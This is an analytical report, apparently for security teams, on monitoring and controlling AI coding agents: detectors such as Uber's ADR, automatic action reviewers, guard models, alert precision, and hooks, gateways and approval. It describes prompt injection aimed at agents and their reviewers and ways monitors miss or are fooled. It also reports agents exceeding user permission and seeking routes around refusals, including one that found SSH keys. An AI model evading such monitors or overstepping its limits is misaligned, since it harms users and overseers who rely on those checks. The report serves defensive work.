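Li and colleagues also tested ADR with one part removed at a time. The published recall figures don't all fit a total of 42 attacks. Recall without triage, for example, is 0.805, but 33 out of 42 is 0.786 and 34 out of 42 is 0.810. A total of 41 fits exactly. The counts below are inferences from the published recall and F1 scores, except the counts for full ADR and the number of false alarms without triage, which Li and colleagues report.

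| Version | Published recall | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ADR | 0.667 | 28 of 42 | 0 |
| Without triage | 0.805 | 33 of 41 | 2 |
| Without tool source code | 0.571 | 24 of 42 | 5 |
| Without threat intelligence | 0.585 | 24 of 41 | 2 |
| Without company policy | 0.675 | 27 of 40 | 0 |

Some versions are apparently missing one or two attack tasks, perhaps because a run failed, so small differences between versions are unreliable. Recall seems to rise slightly without the policy store, but that version probably caught one attack fewer out of a smaller total. Li and colleagues say that removing source code hurt recall the most, but the version without source code and the version without threat intelligence each seem to have caught 24 attacks. The difference in false alarms is clearer. They seem to have increased without source code, as expected, since source code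 can show that a suspicious tool is harmless.

Li and colleagues also don't report how much the scores vary between repeated runs. A language model's verdicts can change from run to run, so a gap of three or four attacks might be partly due to chance.

The effect of triage is easier to trust, because an attack that triage clears never reaches the reasoning agent. Triage seems to have lost about five attacks, despite the instruction to escalate when in doubt. The reasoning agent missed about eight even when it reviewed every session. A company could catch the five by paying for a full review of every session, but it would also get more false alarms, and two in 260 would be a large number at Uber's volume.

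Elastic also found that context improves a model's verdicts. It uses AI agents to judge the ordinary security alerts in its own SOC, and their verdicts went from 60% to 92% correct without a change of model. Elastic achieved this by giving the agents the investigation guide for each detection rule, information about the user from the company's personnel system, and the reasons analysts had given for closing cases under the same rule in the past 30 days. An agent that relies on past closures may repeat the analysts' mistakes.

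The software company Figma has had a similar experience, according to InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026). Its agents search past alerts and more than 100 other data sources. They also have a memory of earlier cases, team guidance and how the databases are organised, which Figma's engineers found did the most to make the system useful over time. Staff now resolve complex alerts about 70% faster. The agents also lower the severity of some alerts, which has cut the number that interrupt on-call staff by 20%. That is an improvement only if the downgraded alerts were minor, and InfoQ gives no figure for mistakes. Like Elastic's, these figures come from ordinary security alerts, so they don't show how well a model detects dangerous agent sessions.

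### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

The best published figures on reviewing real agent activity come from companies that sell coding agents. Their reviewers check individual actions before they run and ADR examines recorded sessions, but the judgement involved is much the same.

Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code also has two stages. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when unsure. If the result is block, the same model reviews the case again, reasoning through it before deciding.

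| Test set | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: wrongly flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, when one user said "Clean up the PR", the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

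Anthropic's August update, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, so the improvement probably isn't limited to the examples it worked from.

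The same update compares the reviewer with people. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and even less often after 50 or more approval requests. The reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had little to lose in an artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than employees working on their own systems, but the gap is very large.

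*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's internal agents. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. GPT-5.4 reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

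The reviewer's 99% approval rate means that it rarely blocks actions, but doesn't measure whether its approvals were right. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic tests to check this. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's request. It also denied 99.3% of injected actions in three serious categories, such as leaking secrets, but only 90.2% when the test included less serious ones. According to the OpenAI team, most of the additional actions it missed were too minor to block.

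An outside test commissioned by Anthropic gave a less favorable result. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% of the attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8% succeeded with Auto-review, so the sandbox and the reviewer together stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result. Anthropic chose the tester and sells the competing product, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

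Results can get much worse when requests are ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Claude Code let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission, a miss rate of 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the reviewer, because Claude Code automatically allows actions such as edits inside the project folder. Among the types of action the reviewer checked, the miss rate was still 70%. The test doesn't show what happens in ordinary use, but its results matter for companies with many similarly named databases or jobs.

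### Misleading the reviewer

The same attacks that deceive an agent can also deceive the model reviewing it. A poisoned document may contain text aimed at the reviewer as well as the agent, and a deceived agent may repeat the attacker's false claims to the reviewer.

Anthropic limits what its reviewer reads. The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the tools. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address and the agent follows it, the reviewer never reads the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent. Anthropic found that adding the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at recognising actions that went too far. With the tool calls alone, the reviewer missed even fewer of these actions, but it also blocked actions the user had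 plainly asked for.

The reviewer doesn't see tool results, so if an agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. A separate check scans tool results for injected instructions and warns the agent, but it doesn't give the reviewer those results.

ADR gives its reviewer the agent's reasoning and the tool results. This helps an analyst find the ticket or web page that started an attack, but it also exposes the reviewer to any malicious instructions in that text. The source-code lookup carries the same risk, because whoever writes a malicious tool also writes the comments in its code.

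Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may try to influence both tiers. Their safeguards are fixed model and prompt versions, change control and benchmark reruns, which protect better against accidental damage than against adaptive attackers. OpenAI's human and automated testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues are fixing those cases but don't expect this kind of reviewer to ever offer firm guarantees.

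A company could also limit the damage by running two reviews, one that decides from the prompt and the actions alone and one that reads everything and explains what happened, and sending disagreements to an analyst. The reviewer should also have as little power as possible. ADR's reviewer has only lookup tools, so an attacker who fools it can hide an attack but can't easily use the reviewer to carry one out. Figma's agents can propose code changes, so the company builds limits into the tools, according to tl;dr sec's *Figma's Agentic Detection, Agent Identity, Uber's Agent-(E)DR*. The agents' changes start as drafts by default, which is safer than relying on an instruction in a prompt.

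Reviewers can also overlook things the agent failed to do. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that existing guard models mainly check whether an agent is doing something forbidden. An agent that has to replace a leaked key might create a new one and never cancel the old one. The leaked key would then still work, even though every action the agent took was allowed.

### When the model changes

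A detector built on an outside model can change when the provider updates that model. Newer models usually make better reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both spotting risks and understanding what the user wanted. But an upgrade can also break a working detector. Feng and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 to judge complete agent sessions because the newer GPT-5.5 often refused to answer. The sessions contained harmful activity, which a security reviewer has to read.

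When the reviewing model refuses to give a verdict, the detector's software should send the session to a second model or an analyst. If it treats the missing verdict as "no threat found", the most alarming sessions may be the ones that pass without an alert. A sudden rise in refusals should also raise an alert.

Pinning the model version, as Uber does, prevents unexpected changes for a while, but providers eventually retire old models. Before switching, a company can run both the old and new models on its recent sessions and have an analyst read the cases where their results differ.

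### Small models trained as guards

A company can also avoid some of these changes by running its own guard model. In 2026 researchers released several small ones trained specifically on agent sessions. The original *AgentDoG* comes in sizes from 4 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own hardware. It judges the whole session, because an agent can do harm halfway through and still finish with a harmless reply. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) runs this check while the agent is in use, before the user receives the final answer, so it can stop a bad answer but not the actions that came before it.

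StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model, can also check each tool call before it runs. Zheng and colleagues trained it on groups of four related sessions. Three of them, one unsafe and two safe, are identical up to the risky step. The agent takes that step in the unsafe session, refuses in one safe session, and finds a safe way to continue in the other. The fourth session uses the same tools for harmless work, so that StepGuard doesn't learn to treat particular tools as dangerous.

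StepGuard reports separately whether the agent acted unsafely and whether the session contains a source of risk, so it can flag a poisoned ticket even when the agent ignored it. StepGuard averaged 83.0% accuracy on three benchmarks of complete sessions, the same as GPT-5.4. On individual steps, it scored slightly higher, with 84.8% to GPT-5.4's 81.3%. In live tests on two benchmarks, it cut the attack success rate by 77% compared with no guard, while the share of tasks the agent completed fell by 2.8 percentage points.

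Feng and colleagues show that training can greatly improve a model's ability to detect unsafe sessions. Qwen3-Guard-8B, a general safety model, initially caught only 1% of them in one test. Training it on sessions built around a fixed list of threats raised this to 61%, adding threats from recent research raised it to 80%, and further training aimed at the model's mistakes raised it to 91%. GPT-5.4 caught 85% without special training.

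The results on false alarms are weaker. The published scores imply that this test contained 195 unsafe sessions and 68 safe ones. The trained guard seems to have flagged about 26 of the safe sessions (38%), and GPT-5.4 about 39 (57%). Feng and colleagues built the test from tasks designed to cause harm and counted a session as safe if the agent refused or failed. The false-alarm rate should be lower on ordinary office work, but the test doesn't show how much lower.

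With that many false alarms, the guard couldn't send alerts straight to analysts. It might still work as the first tier of a system like ADR, where GPT-4o in that role escalated more than half of the harmless benchmark tasks and accounted for much of the cost. A small model on the company's own hardware could do the job more cheaply, and fewer sensitive sessions would go to an outside provider. Before relying on one, the company should check which attacks the guard misses in the company's own sessions, because those attacks would never reach the second tier.

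## False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector that makes few mistakes can still raise mostly false alarms, because harmless sessions vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector has a recall of 66.7% (ADR's score on Uber's own benchmark) and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 200,000 sessions a day, Uber's figure for 2026, a typical day looks like this:

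- 20 sessions are attacks, and the detector catches about 13 of them.
- 199,980 sessions are harmless, and the detector flags about 200 of them.

Analysts receive about 213 alerts, of which 13 are correct, so precision is about 6%.

### From error rates to precision

The general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is:

precision = (p × R) ÷ (p × R + (1 − p) × F)

Here p is the share of sessions that are attacks, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. The top line is the share of all sessions that are attacks and raise an alert. The bottom line adds the share that are harmless and raise one anyway. In the example:

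(0.0001 × 0.667) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.667 + 0.9999 × 0.001) = 0.0625

Better recall hardly helps, because a detector that caught all 20 attacks would still have a precision of only 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to 40%. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than one in 15,000 harmless sessions.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to software that monitors computers for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it caught 70% of them, precision would fall only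 to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what such a detector can achieve. Citing studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, he also suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

The calculation works only if all three rates use the same unit, because a small error rate per tool call can become a much higher rate per session. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code wrongly flagged 0.4% of tool calls. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a session with 28.5 calls, the average on Uber's benchmark, would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a blocked action, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

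Published tests rarely use realistic attack rates. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the eleven varied that share. Among the detectors they tested themselves, one simple classifier had a respectable AUROC of 0.879 but would raise about 12 false alerts for every correct one if 2% of sessions were attacks.

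That classifier flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless the vendor also describes the harmless sessions in the test.

Estimates of precision can be too high even when they account for the base rate. In *StepShield* (2026), a model reviewer had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. The paper calculates that 60% of the reviewer's alerts would be correct if 8.1% of sessions went wrong, which it calls a realistic rate. At one attack in 10,000 sessions, the same reviewer would have a precision of 0.17%, or about one correct alert in 590.

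### What ADR's benchmark results can support

ADR raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, but at 95% confidence its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.15%. At that rate, the chance of no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks is (1 − 0.0115)^260, or about 5%. With 200,000 sessions a day, the same rate would produce about 2,300 false alarms daily, and an analyst who spent 20 minutes on each would need about 770 hours to clear them.

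A much larger test would narrow this range. It would take about 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

ADR's recall is also uncertain. It caught 28 of 42 attacks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 79% (Wilson's method). Both calculations treat the benchmark's tasks as a random sample of what ADR would see in production. The real uncertainty is greater because the sample isn't random, as GPT-4 wrote some of the harmless tasks.

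Attacks make up 13.9% of the benchmark. The table shows how precision would change at lower attack rates, with recall fixed at 66.7%.

| Share of sessions that are attacks | Precision if F = 0.1% | Precision if F = 1.15% |
|---|---|---|
| 13.9% (the benchmark) | 99% | 90% |
| 1% | 87% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 6% | 0.6% |

The version of ADR without triage raised two false alarms on the benchmark and had 94% precision, but most of its alerts would be false in production if attacks were rare. At Uber's volume, the same false-alarm rate, about 0.8%, would produce roughly 1,540 false alarms a day. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, there would be about 16 correct alerts a day. Li and colleagues say that in production they use a setting that favours precision over recall, to keep the number of false alarms manageable.

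The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption. Uber hasn't published what share of its sessions are attacks, and may not be able to know. Li and colleagues say only that leaks of credentials and data are relatively common and that other kinds of attack are "exceedingly rare".

### Uber's review queue

Uber's analysts labelled 34% of the sessions that ADR sent them for review as true positives, 17% as genuine but not malicious, and 49% as false positives. The 17% came mainly from Uber's own security testers, whose job includes behaving like attackers.

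Precision is therefore 34% or 51%, depending on whether alerts about the testers count as correct detections. The 51% figure is fairer for judging the detector, because ADR recognised behaviour that looked like an attack, but 34% is more useful for planning analysts' time.

Both figures are far above the 6% in the example, mainly because they cover more than attacks. The most frequent true positives were exposed credentials, which are much more common than attacks, and a higher base rate raises precision. Uber's precision on deliberate attacks alone could be much lower, but the published labels don't separate those attacks from other true positives.

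The labels aren't enough to calculate a false-positive rate either, because Li and colleagues don't report the number of alerts. If analysts received 50 alerts a day, about 25 would be false. Those 25 would be 0.25% of daily sessions at the late-2025 volume of 10,000, but only 0.012% at 200,000.

Uber could cut the 17% by identifying testers to ADR. Exempting their accounts would be risky, because an attacker who took over one could work unnoticed. Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* describes a better approach, comparing each tester's activity with the scope of the authorised test. In a three-week trial with about 6,000 sessions, Snowflake's system found risky activity by every tester but raised no alerts, because the activity was within scope.

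Li and colleagues defend the 49% by arguing that many of these alerts were deliberate escalations of complex sessions. This is partly convincing. A benchmark requires a verdict on every task, but a deployed detector can reasonably pass a difficult session to a person without calling it an attack.

But each escalation takes an analyst's time, and long, complicated sessions are probably the slowest to review. Li and colleagues don't say how many of the false positives were deliberate escalations, or how often similar escalations uncovered a real problem. Escalations would be well worth the effort if one in five did, but hard to justify if only one in 500 did. Routinely escalating complex sessions is also somewhat at odds with a setting that favours precision. Uber could resolve this by labelling escalations separately from alerts and publishing the precision of each.

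### Estimating how many attacks a detector misses

Analysts can calculate precision from the alerts they review, but recall also depends on the attacks that raised no alert. Nobody normally reviews unflagged sessions, so Uber's recall in production is unknown. A company can estimate its own recall by planting attacks or reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions.

A test team plants attacks by staging them on real machines with harmless payloads, then counts how many raise an alert. If the detector catches 70 of 100, its recall on those attacks is between 60% and 78% at 95% confidence. Using real machines also tests log collection, so a broken parser shows up as a run of missed attacks. The analysts shouldn't know which sessions are tests, but someone must be able to call off the response. Precision calculations should leave out the planted attacks, because including them would make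 the detector look better than it is.

The estimate covers only attacks like the planted ones. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks but 17% of real cases of overreach. These behaviours differ, so the gap doesn't show that synthetic tests are always too easy, but a company that had run only the first test would have trusted the reviewer far too much. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks doesn't apply to real traffic.

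Random sampling can find problems that nobody thought to plant. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) describes the method for medical records. Reviewers check every record the algorithm flagged and a random sample of the rest, then use the missed cases in the sample to estimate the total. If they read one in every 200 unflagged records and find three missed cases, they estimate that the algorithm missed 600.

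Estimating recall from a random sample of unflagged sessions works badly when missed attacks are very rare. In the example at the start of this section, the detector misses seven attacks among roughly 200,000 unflagged sessions. A random sample of 1,000 has only a 3.5% chance of including any of them. The true recall is about 65%, but a sample with no missed attacks gives an estimate of 100%, and a sample with one gives an estimate of 200 missed attacks and 6% recall. For a 95% chance of finding even one missed attack, reviewers would have to read about 70,000 of the day's unflagged sessions.

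Sampling is more practical for common problems such as exposed credentials. *SemReuse* (2026), a paper about database queries, gives a formula for showing that recall is at least some target t. If reviewers have confirmed G real cases, the detector must have missed no more than G × (1 − t) ÷ t others to meet the target. Suppose analysts confirm 300 exposures in a day and want to show a recall of at least 75%. The detector can then have missed no more than 100. To show this with 200,000 unflagged sessions, reviewers would need to read about 6,000 at random and find no exposures.

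Reviewers can get more from the same effort by reading more of the sessions most likely to contain a missed attack. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that simple random samples give unbiased but very variable estimates when errors are rare, and describes ways to sample likely errors more heavily. For example, a company might read one in ten of the unflagged sessions that opened a credentials file, and one in 400 of the rest. Each missed attack found would then count as ten in the first group and 400 in the second.

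Even so, the results can be imprecise. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used this kind of design to test automated scanners on records of agents' work. Reviewers aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark, but they struggled to find the 100 confirmed violations they wanted, so the confidence intervals for recall were wide.

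Language models can do some of the reading. In a trial on about 12,000 sessions from engineering staff, Snowflake had three models review every session, including those its detector had cleared, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. The detector had flagged three users, one of them correctly. A company with a system like ADR could also send a random 1% of the sessions that triage clears to the full review. At Uber's volume and the published prices, that would be about 800 sessions and $24 a day. This would reveal attacks that triage missed, but not those that the full review also misses, so people still need to read some sessions that every model has cleared.

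### Setting a threshold from review capacity

Many detectors give each session a score, and the company chooses the score above which a session raises an alert. That choice should start from the number of alerts analysts can review properly. Two analysts who each spend six hours a day on alerts, at 20 minutes per alert, can review 36 a day. With 200,000 sessions a day, they can review alerts on 0.018% of sessions.

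The team can then run the detector silently for a few weeks, count how many sessions exceed each possible threshold, and measure recall on planted attacks at the same thresholds. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Alerts per day | Planted attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 900 | 88 of 100 |
| 0.70 | 180 | 79 of 100 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 61 of 100 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 45 of 100 |

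If the team can review 36 alerts a day, it would choose a threshold of 0.90, which leaves a little slack for busy days. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would catch 18 more of the planted attacks but require five times as many analysts. Managers can use the table to decide whether that is worth paying for. If they chose 0.70 without hiring anyone, about 144 alerts a day would go unread, and the team would not benefit from the extra recall.

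*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares detectors by the share of attacks they find within a fixed number of false alarms a day. The tests used a simulated company's computer logs rather than agent sessions. A set of fixed patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 a day, it found 1%. The best method, which combined weak signals about linked users, devices and services, found 71% when limited to ten a day. The simulation assumed unusually complete logs, and on one set of real logs, Canale's detectors found the attackers within the limit only once.

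A second model can shorten the alert queue, but it can also remove real attacks. In Canale's tests, a language model removed 90% of the false positives it reviewed, along with 31–44% of the attacks. A fixed rule that sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, regardless of the model's output, greatly reduced these losses.

ADR's published design has no single score to adjust. According to Li and colleagues, the main control is the triage policy, which determines how many sessions get the full review. A company could still apply the same method by testing several versions of the policy and counting the alerts each produces.

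Using the same limit for every type of alert can also let common problems crowd out rare ones. At Uber, there were soon more credential alerts than people could review, and many of them were correct. A company can avoid this by giving each type of alert its own threshold and share of the analysts' time, so that 30 leaked passwords don't delay the review of one suspected intrusion.

The company can wait for more evidence before acting on a weak alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. In the opening example, a single alert has a 6% chance of being correct. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the session, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the chance would rise to about 98%. In practice, the same complicated codebase may cause false alarms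 in both detectors, so the gain would be smaller. Requiring both alerts would also cut recall from 67% to 44%, and waiting gives a real attacker more time.

Thresholds need regular checks because a company's agents and tools change and its use of them grows. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from their simple classifier, to imitate a company where every tool was new, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold. Resetting a threshold on recent sessions can bring the number of alerts back down, but it doesn't restore the detector's ability to tell attacks from harmless work. In Canale's simulation of growth, making the company's systems ten times larger halved the share of attacks found within the same daily limit. Uber's 2026 session count was twenty times its October 2025 count, so a threshold that suited its analysts in October would have given them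 too many alerts by the later count.

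## Blocking, containment and response

The ADR Sensor collects logs once an hour. If a developer pastes a working database password into a prompt at 10:05 and the Sensor next runs at 11:00, the model provider has had the password for 55 minutes before detection starts. The alert still lets the company cancel the password, but the company cannot recall the provider's copy.

Li and colleagues found that at Uber, a credential had often left the company before the alert appeared, and there were soon too many alerts for analysts to review by hand. The security team worked with the owners of the exposed credentials to replace them, then moved the check so that it runs before the prompt leaves the laptop.

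### Uber's credential hook

Cursor and Claude Code added hooks in late 2025. Uber's hook runs just before the agent sends a prompt. It looks for known key formats and random-looking strings without using a language model, and can block the prompt if it finds a likely secret.

Of the 212 credentials this filter flagged across hundreds of thousands of sessions, 206 were real, which gives the 97.2% precision cited earlier. With only six false matches, Uber can reasonably block automatically, although a single harmless string may have interrupted more than one person.

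The hook's precision was 97.2%, meaning that 97.2% of its detections were correct. A press report wrongly described this figure as the share of leaks that the hook blocked, which Li and colleagues did not publish. Precision does not count missed leaks, so it would be 97.2% whether the hook missed 50 credentials and caught about 80% of the total, or missed 600 and caught about 26%.

The hook also scans only prompts, so it misses a credential stored in a file, which reaches the model as a tool result after the agent opens the file. Catching that would take another hook that runs after tool calls. Pattern matching also can't judge an agent's actions. Li and colleagues describe real-time checks on actions as an "open direction" in their conference slides.

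### Allow, hold, modify or block

When an agent tries to send a customer list to an analytics firm, a control that runs before the transfer can allow it, hold it until a person approves, modify it by removing the customers' names, or block it. Modification is the easiest to get wrong, because an agent that isn't told about the change may report that it sent the full list.

Companies can enforce these decisions in three places.

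| | Hook | Gateway | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Inside the agent program's loop | Between the agent and its model or tools | Around the agent's processes |
| What it can check | Prompts, tool calls and their arguments | Traffic that passes through it | Files, programs and network addresses |
| Possible decisions | All four, depending on the product | All four, if the company builds an approval step | Mainly allow or block |
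| Common way around it | Someone changes the hook's settings, or a script does more than its name suggests | The agent connects to a tool directly | The agent misuses a route that the sandbox permits |

An agent that can edit its own settings can weaken a hook. NVIDIA's red team warns that an attacker who can write to files such as `hooks.json` or a shell's startup file can get code to run later, even if the agent has no command-line tool. The settings therefore need to be stored where the agent can't change them.

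An agent also rarely stops when an action is blocked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. Users often want this, but Uber's agent with the expired certificate was also looking for another path when it found SSH keys.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code returns a reason with each refusal and instructs the agent not to work around it. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. Because the agent can try again after a refusal, it usually finds an acceptable alternative, and the session continues even when the refusal was a mistake.

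### How a gateway's design affects attacks

A gateway determines which tools the agent sees, so its design can affect security before it blocks anything. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP gateways. Four were "flattened" gateways, which give the agent the full list of tools at the start. The other three were "hierarchical" gateways, which give the agent a few discovery tools for finding the others as needed.

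The benchmark has 524 tasks. Of these, 450 use simulated customer-management, finance and travel systems. A third of the 450 are harmless, a third contain direct attacks in the user's prompt, and a third contain indirect attacks hidden in tools or the data they return. The other 74 are harmless tasks on real MCP servers. To imitate a large company, the researchers added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools from a pool of 11,118. A program checked what the agent had done to the system.

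These are the average results on the simulated systems with GPT-5.4:

| | Flattened | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 44.2% | 44.7% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| Harmless tasks completed with 1,500 extra tools | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| Time per task with no extra tools | 20.8 seconds | 30.1 seconds |
| Time per task with 1,500 extra tools | 64.1 seconds | 38.7 seconds |

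Malicious tools accounted for almost all of the security gap between flattened and hierarchical gateways. A flattened gateway shows the agent every tool's description, including any hidden instructions, while a hierarchical one shows a malicious tool only if the agent's search returns it. Neither design helps much against malicious instructions in a ticket, because the agent has to read the ticket to do its job.

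Results also depend on the model. With the older, weaker GPT-5.1, agents completed 75.3% of harmless tasks through flattened gateways but only 47.5% through hierarchical ones, because they struggled to find the right tools. Attacks very rarely succeeded through one hierarchical gateway in that test, but its agent completed only 23.3% of harmless tasks and probably failed at the attacker's tasks for the same reason.

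Each result comes from a single run, and the hierarchical gateways differed widely, with indirect attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeding 21.3% to 38.0% of the time. Zheng and colleagues used the gateways' default settings, so the benchmark mainly measures how gateways present tools rather than how well a company's blocking rules would work. A company with thousands of tools and a capable model has good reason to choose a hierarchical gateway, but it shouldn't rely on one to stop attacks.

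### Approval by people

Holding an action until a person approves it may be less safe than it looks. At Uber, some people approve more than 50 actions in a session and others switch approval off. Li and colleagues conclude that this amounts to "no real oversight".

Claude Code's users behave similarly, approving 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more closely. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval switched off. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, described earlier, people rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

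Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

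Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The survey relied on self-reports from a sample that was not representative. Even so, it gives little reason to expect that security training alone will get developers to review actions more closely.

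Approval requests also often leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

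One remedy is to ask for approval less often. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but need approval to write elsewhere in the home folder or to submit a workflow. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests should also show whether an action can be undone. Since people do push back on plans, a company could ask them to approve the plan and a short list of irreversible actions, and leave the rest to automatic checks.

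Another remedy is to replace the human approver with a model. In the experiment described in the section on language-model review, Anthropic's reviewer blocked far more of the dangerous test commands than people did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose different modes may do different work and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

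### Running a command before approving it

A model reviewer has the same problem with `python3 setup.py` as a person does, because the command's text doesn't show what the script will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs the command first and judges the effects:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container (an isolated environment) in which the agent works. The container has no network access.
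2. It runs the command and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted.
3. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Caper's evaluation used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command but a safe version of the tool. Without a report of the tool's effects, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the twins, and harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks. Six other systems allowed harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks.

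On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 14.8% with Claude Code's automatic reviewer and 19.7% with no approval. The Claude Code test used an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a small Chinese model as the agent, so it doesn't measure the product as Anthropic sells it. The agent also safely finished fewer tasks with Caper, 48.6% compared with 57.4% without approval, mainly because it declined or paused more often.

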